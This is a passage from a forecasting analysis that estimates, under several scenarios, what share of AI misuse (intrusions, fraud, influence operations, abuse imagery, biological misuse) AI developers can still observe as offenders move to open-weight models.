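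The formula leaves out some ways the share could recover. A much better closed model or a steady supply of stolen accounts could bring hackers back. The formula could also overestimate how many of the hackers who need the newest models will stay, since they will stay only if those models help them. If strict safeguards drove them away at the same rate as the other hackers, the central forecast for 2030 would be 15%.

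### The other types of misuse

The same formula gives the ranges for the other four types. Open-weight models can already do nearly everything that fraud, influence operations and sexual-abuse imagery require, so none of this misuse has to stay on closed models in the forecasts. Open-weight models may be able to handle anywhere from 30% to 90% of biological misuse. The yearly switching rates are 5% to 25% for fraud, 10% to 40% for influence operations, and 10% to 50% for sexual-abuse imagery and biological misuse. The low end of each forecast combines the lowest present observable share with the fastest switching rate.

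| Observable share (own estimates) | Now | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Depends most on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious intrusions | 40–75% | 25–70% | 15–65% | 10–55% | How fast hackers switch |
| Fraud | 45–80% | 35–75% | 25–70% | 15–65% | How fast fraudsters switch, especially if defaults change |
| Influence operations | 30–65% | 20–60% | 10–55% | 5–45% | How fast state-backed groups switch |
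| Sexual-abuse imagery | 2–15% | 1–15% | 0–10% | 0–10% | When open models became good enough (2022) |
| Biological misuse | 30–80% | 15–80% | 10–75% | 5–70% | Whether the task needs frontier ability |

Fraudsters have the least reason to stop using closed models, which rarely refuse them. The range for the present share is wide because the published cases come mostly from OpenAI, and many scam centres have Chinese-speaking managers who could as easily use a Chinese app. As with Messenger, the share could fall suddenly if a default changes. For example, if phones came with a capable open-weight model that ran on the device, developers would lose sight of many fraudsters who weren't trying to hide.

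The observable share starts lower for influence operations because at least one large Chinese operation already runs its own models, and propagandists lose little by using a weaker model. Other operators still hide their location to use ChatGPT, so the high end of the forecast remains at 45% in 2030.

For sexual-abuse imagery, the move to open models has mostly happened, though the official numbers can make it look as if AI companies still see a great deal of this misuse. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI in 2025, but nearly three-quarters were Amazon's reports about training data, which contained no usable information on offenders or victims. Only about 182,000 of the others involved offenders who had AI-made abuse images, or who made or tried to make them. Even these reports don't measure the share of misuse that AI developers can see, because a social network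 can report an image that someone made at home with an open model, without any developer seeing it.

The range for biological misuse is very wide because there is little evidence to base it on. No public case shows anyone using a self-hosted model for biological misuse, and it isn't clear whether current open-weight models would help enough. Specialised biological tools, such as those for designing proteins, make the share harder to estimate. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. Someone might plan a project with Claude and do the most sensitive step with one of these tools, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

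### If the lag holds, lengthens or disappears

The central forecasts assume that the lag stays about where it is, which has a probability of about 60% through the end of 2028. Dborin's flat average across 18 tests supports this assumption. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the trend was essentially the same in both, so the lag could be longer than it looks and still be stable.

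There is perhaps a 25% chance that it lengthens substantially because of limits on chips or on publishing weights. The US chip rule of November 2026 could slow Chinese developers, and a serious incident could lead to tighter controls. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031.

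In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert doubts that a US ban on open models above some size would work. He argues that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with deploying one on a large scale, so another country would eventually train and publish such models. But Chinese developers could withhold weights without a ban. Moonshot already sells access to new models before publishing their weights. Willison (2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro was available through its API when Moonshot had only promised the weights. Even if Moonshot never published them, American developers wouldn't see its customers' misuse.

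The remaining 15% is for an open-weight model that matches the best closed models, including those that developers restrict to approved customers. This is less likely than FutureSearch's scenario of a brief first place on a public leaderboard, because those leaderboards leave out restricted models. Even a high score may not show that an open-weight model is as capable as the best closed ones. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that open-weight models keep pace on the main benchmarks but can't match closed models at working reliably as agents in varied situations.

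In the calculation, if open-weight models lag further behind closed ones, those expected in mid-2027 arrive in mid-2028. The yearly rate at which hackers switch to open-weight models also falls from 30% to 20%, because they gain more by staying on closed models. If an open-weight model matches the restricted models by mid-2027, no campaign needs a closed model, and the rate rises to 50%.

A total for all misuse also requires weights for the four types other than biological misuse. Suppose fraud makes up 80% of acts, sexual-abuse imagery 10%, influence operations 8% and serious intrusions 2%. Suppose also that fraud accounts for 35% of the harm, abuse imagery for 15%, influence operations for 5% and intrusions for 45%. The central estimates of the current observable share are 65% for fraud, 6% for abuse imagery and 50% for influence operations, with yearly switching rates of 10%, 25% and 25%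 respectively. These figures are the same in every scenario because existing open-weight models are good enough for all three types.

| Own estimates | Now | End of 2028, lag holds | End of 2028, lag lengthens | End of 2028, open model matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Serious intrusions | 60% | 37% | 47% | 18% |
| All misuse, by count | 58% | 45% | 46% | 45% |
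| All misuse, by harm | 53% | 37% | 42% | 28% |

### Why the count and the harm diverge

The share by count is almost the same in all three scenarios, because most incidents are fraud and fraudsters don't need better models. Someone who followed only the number of incidents couldn't tell whether an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos' successors. The share by harm differs by 14 points between the best and worst cases.

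In each scenario, developers also see a smaller share of the harm than of the acts of misuse. People who expect the most serious offenders to stay on monitored models would predict the opposite. Hackers have more reason to leave than fraudsters do, because closed models refuse hackers' requests more often and the forecast assumes that open-weight models can do most of hackers' work by mid-2027.

The expectation could still be right if the damage is concentrated in the few campaigns that need the newest models. If the 20% of campaigns that always need them caused half of all the damage from intrusions, and the lag stayed the same, the share by harm at the end of 2028 would be 41% instead of 37%. Those campaigns would have to cause about 90% of the damage for the share by harm to equal the share by count.

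The totals exclude biological misuse because a single successful attack could do more harm than all other types of misuse combined. Any weight large enough to reflect that would turn the total into a forecast of biological misuse alone, the type with the least evidence.

The number of cases in developers' logs can also rise while the observable share falls. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to grow from $31 billion in 2026 to $50 billion in 2028 if AI progress is rapid. Suppose losses from AI-aided fraud grow at the same rate, while the share involving developers' systems falls from 65% to 53%. Losses from fraud on those systems would still rise by about 30%, and losses from fraud elsewhere would more than double.
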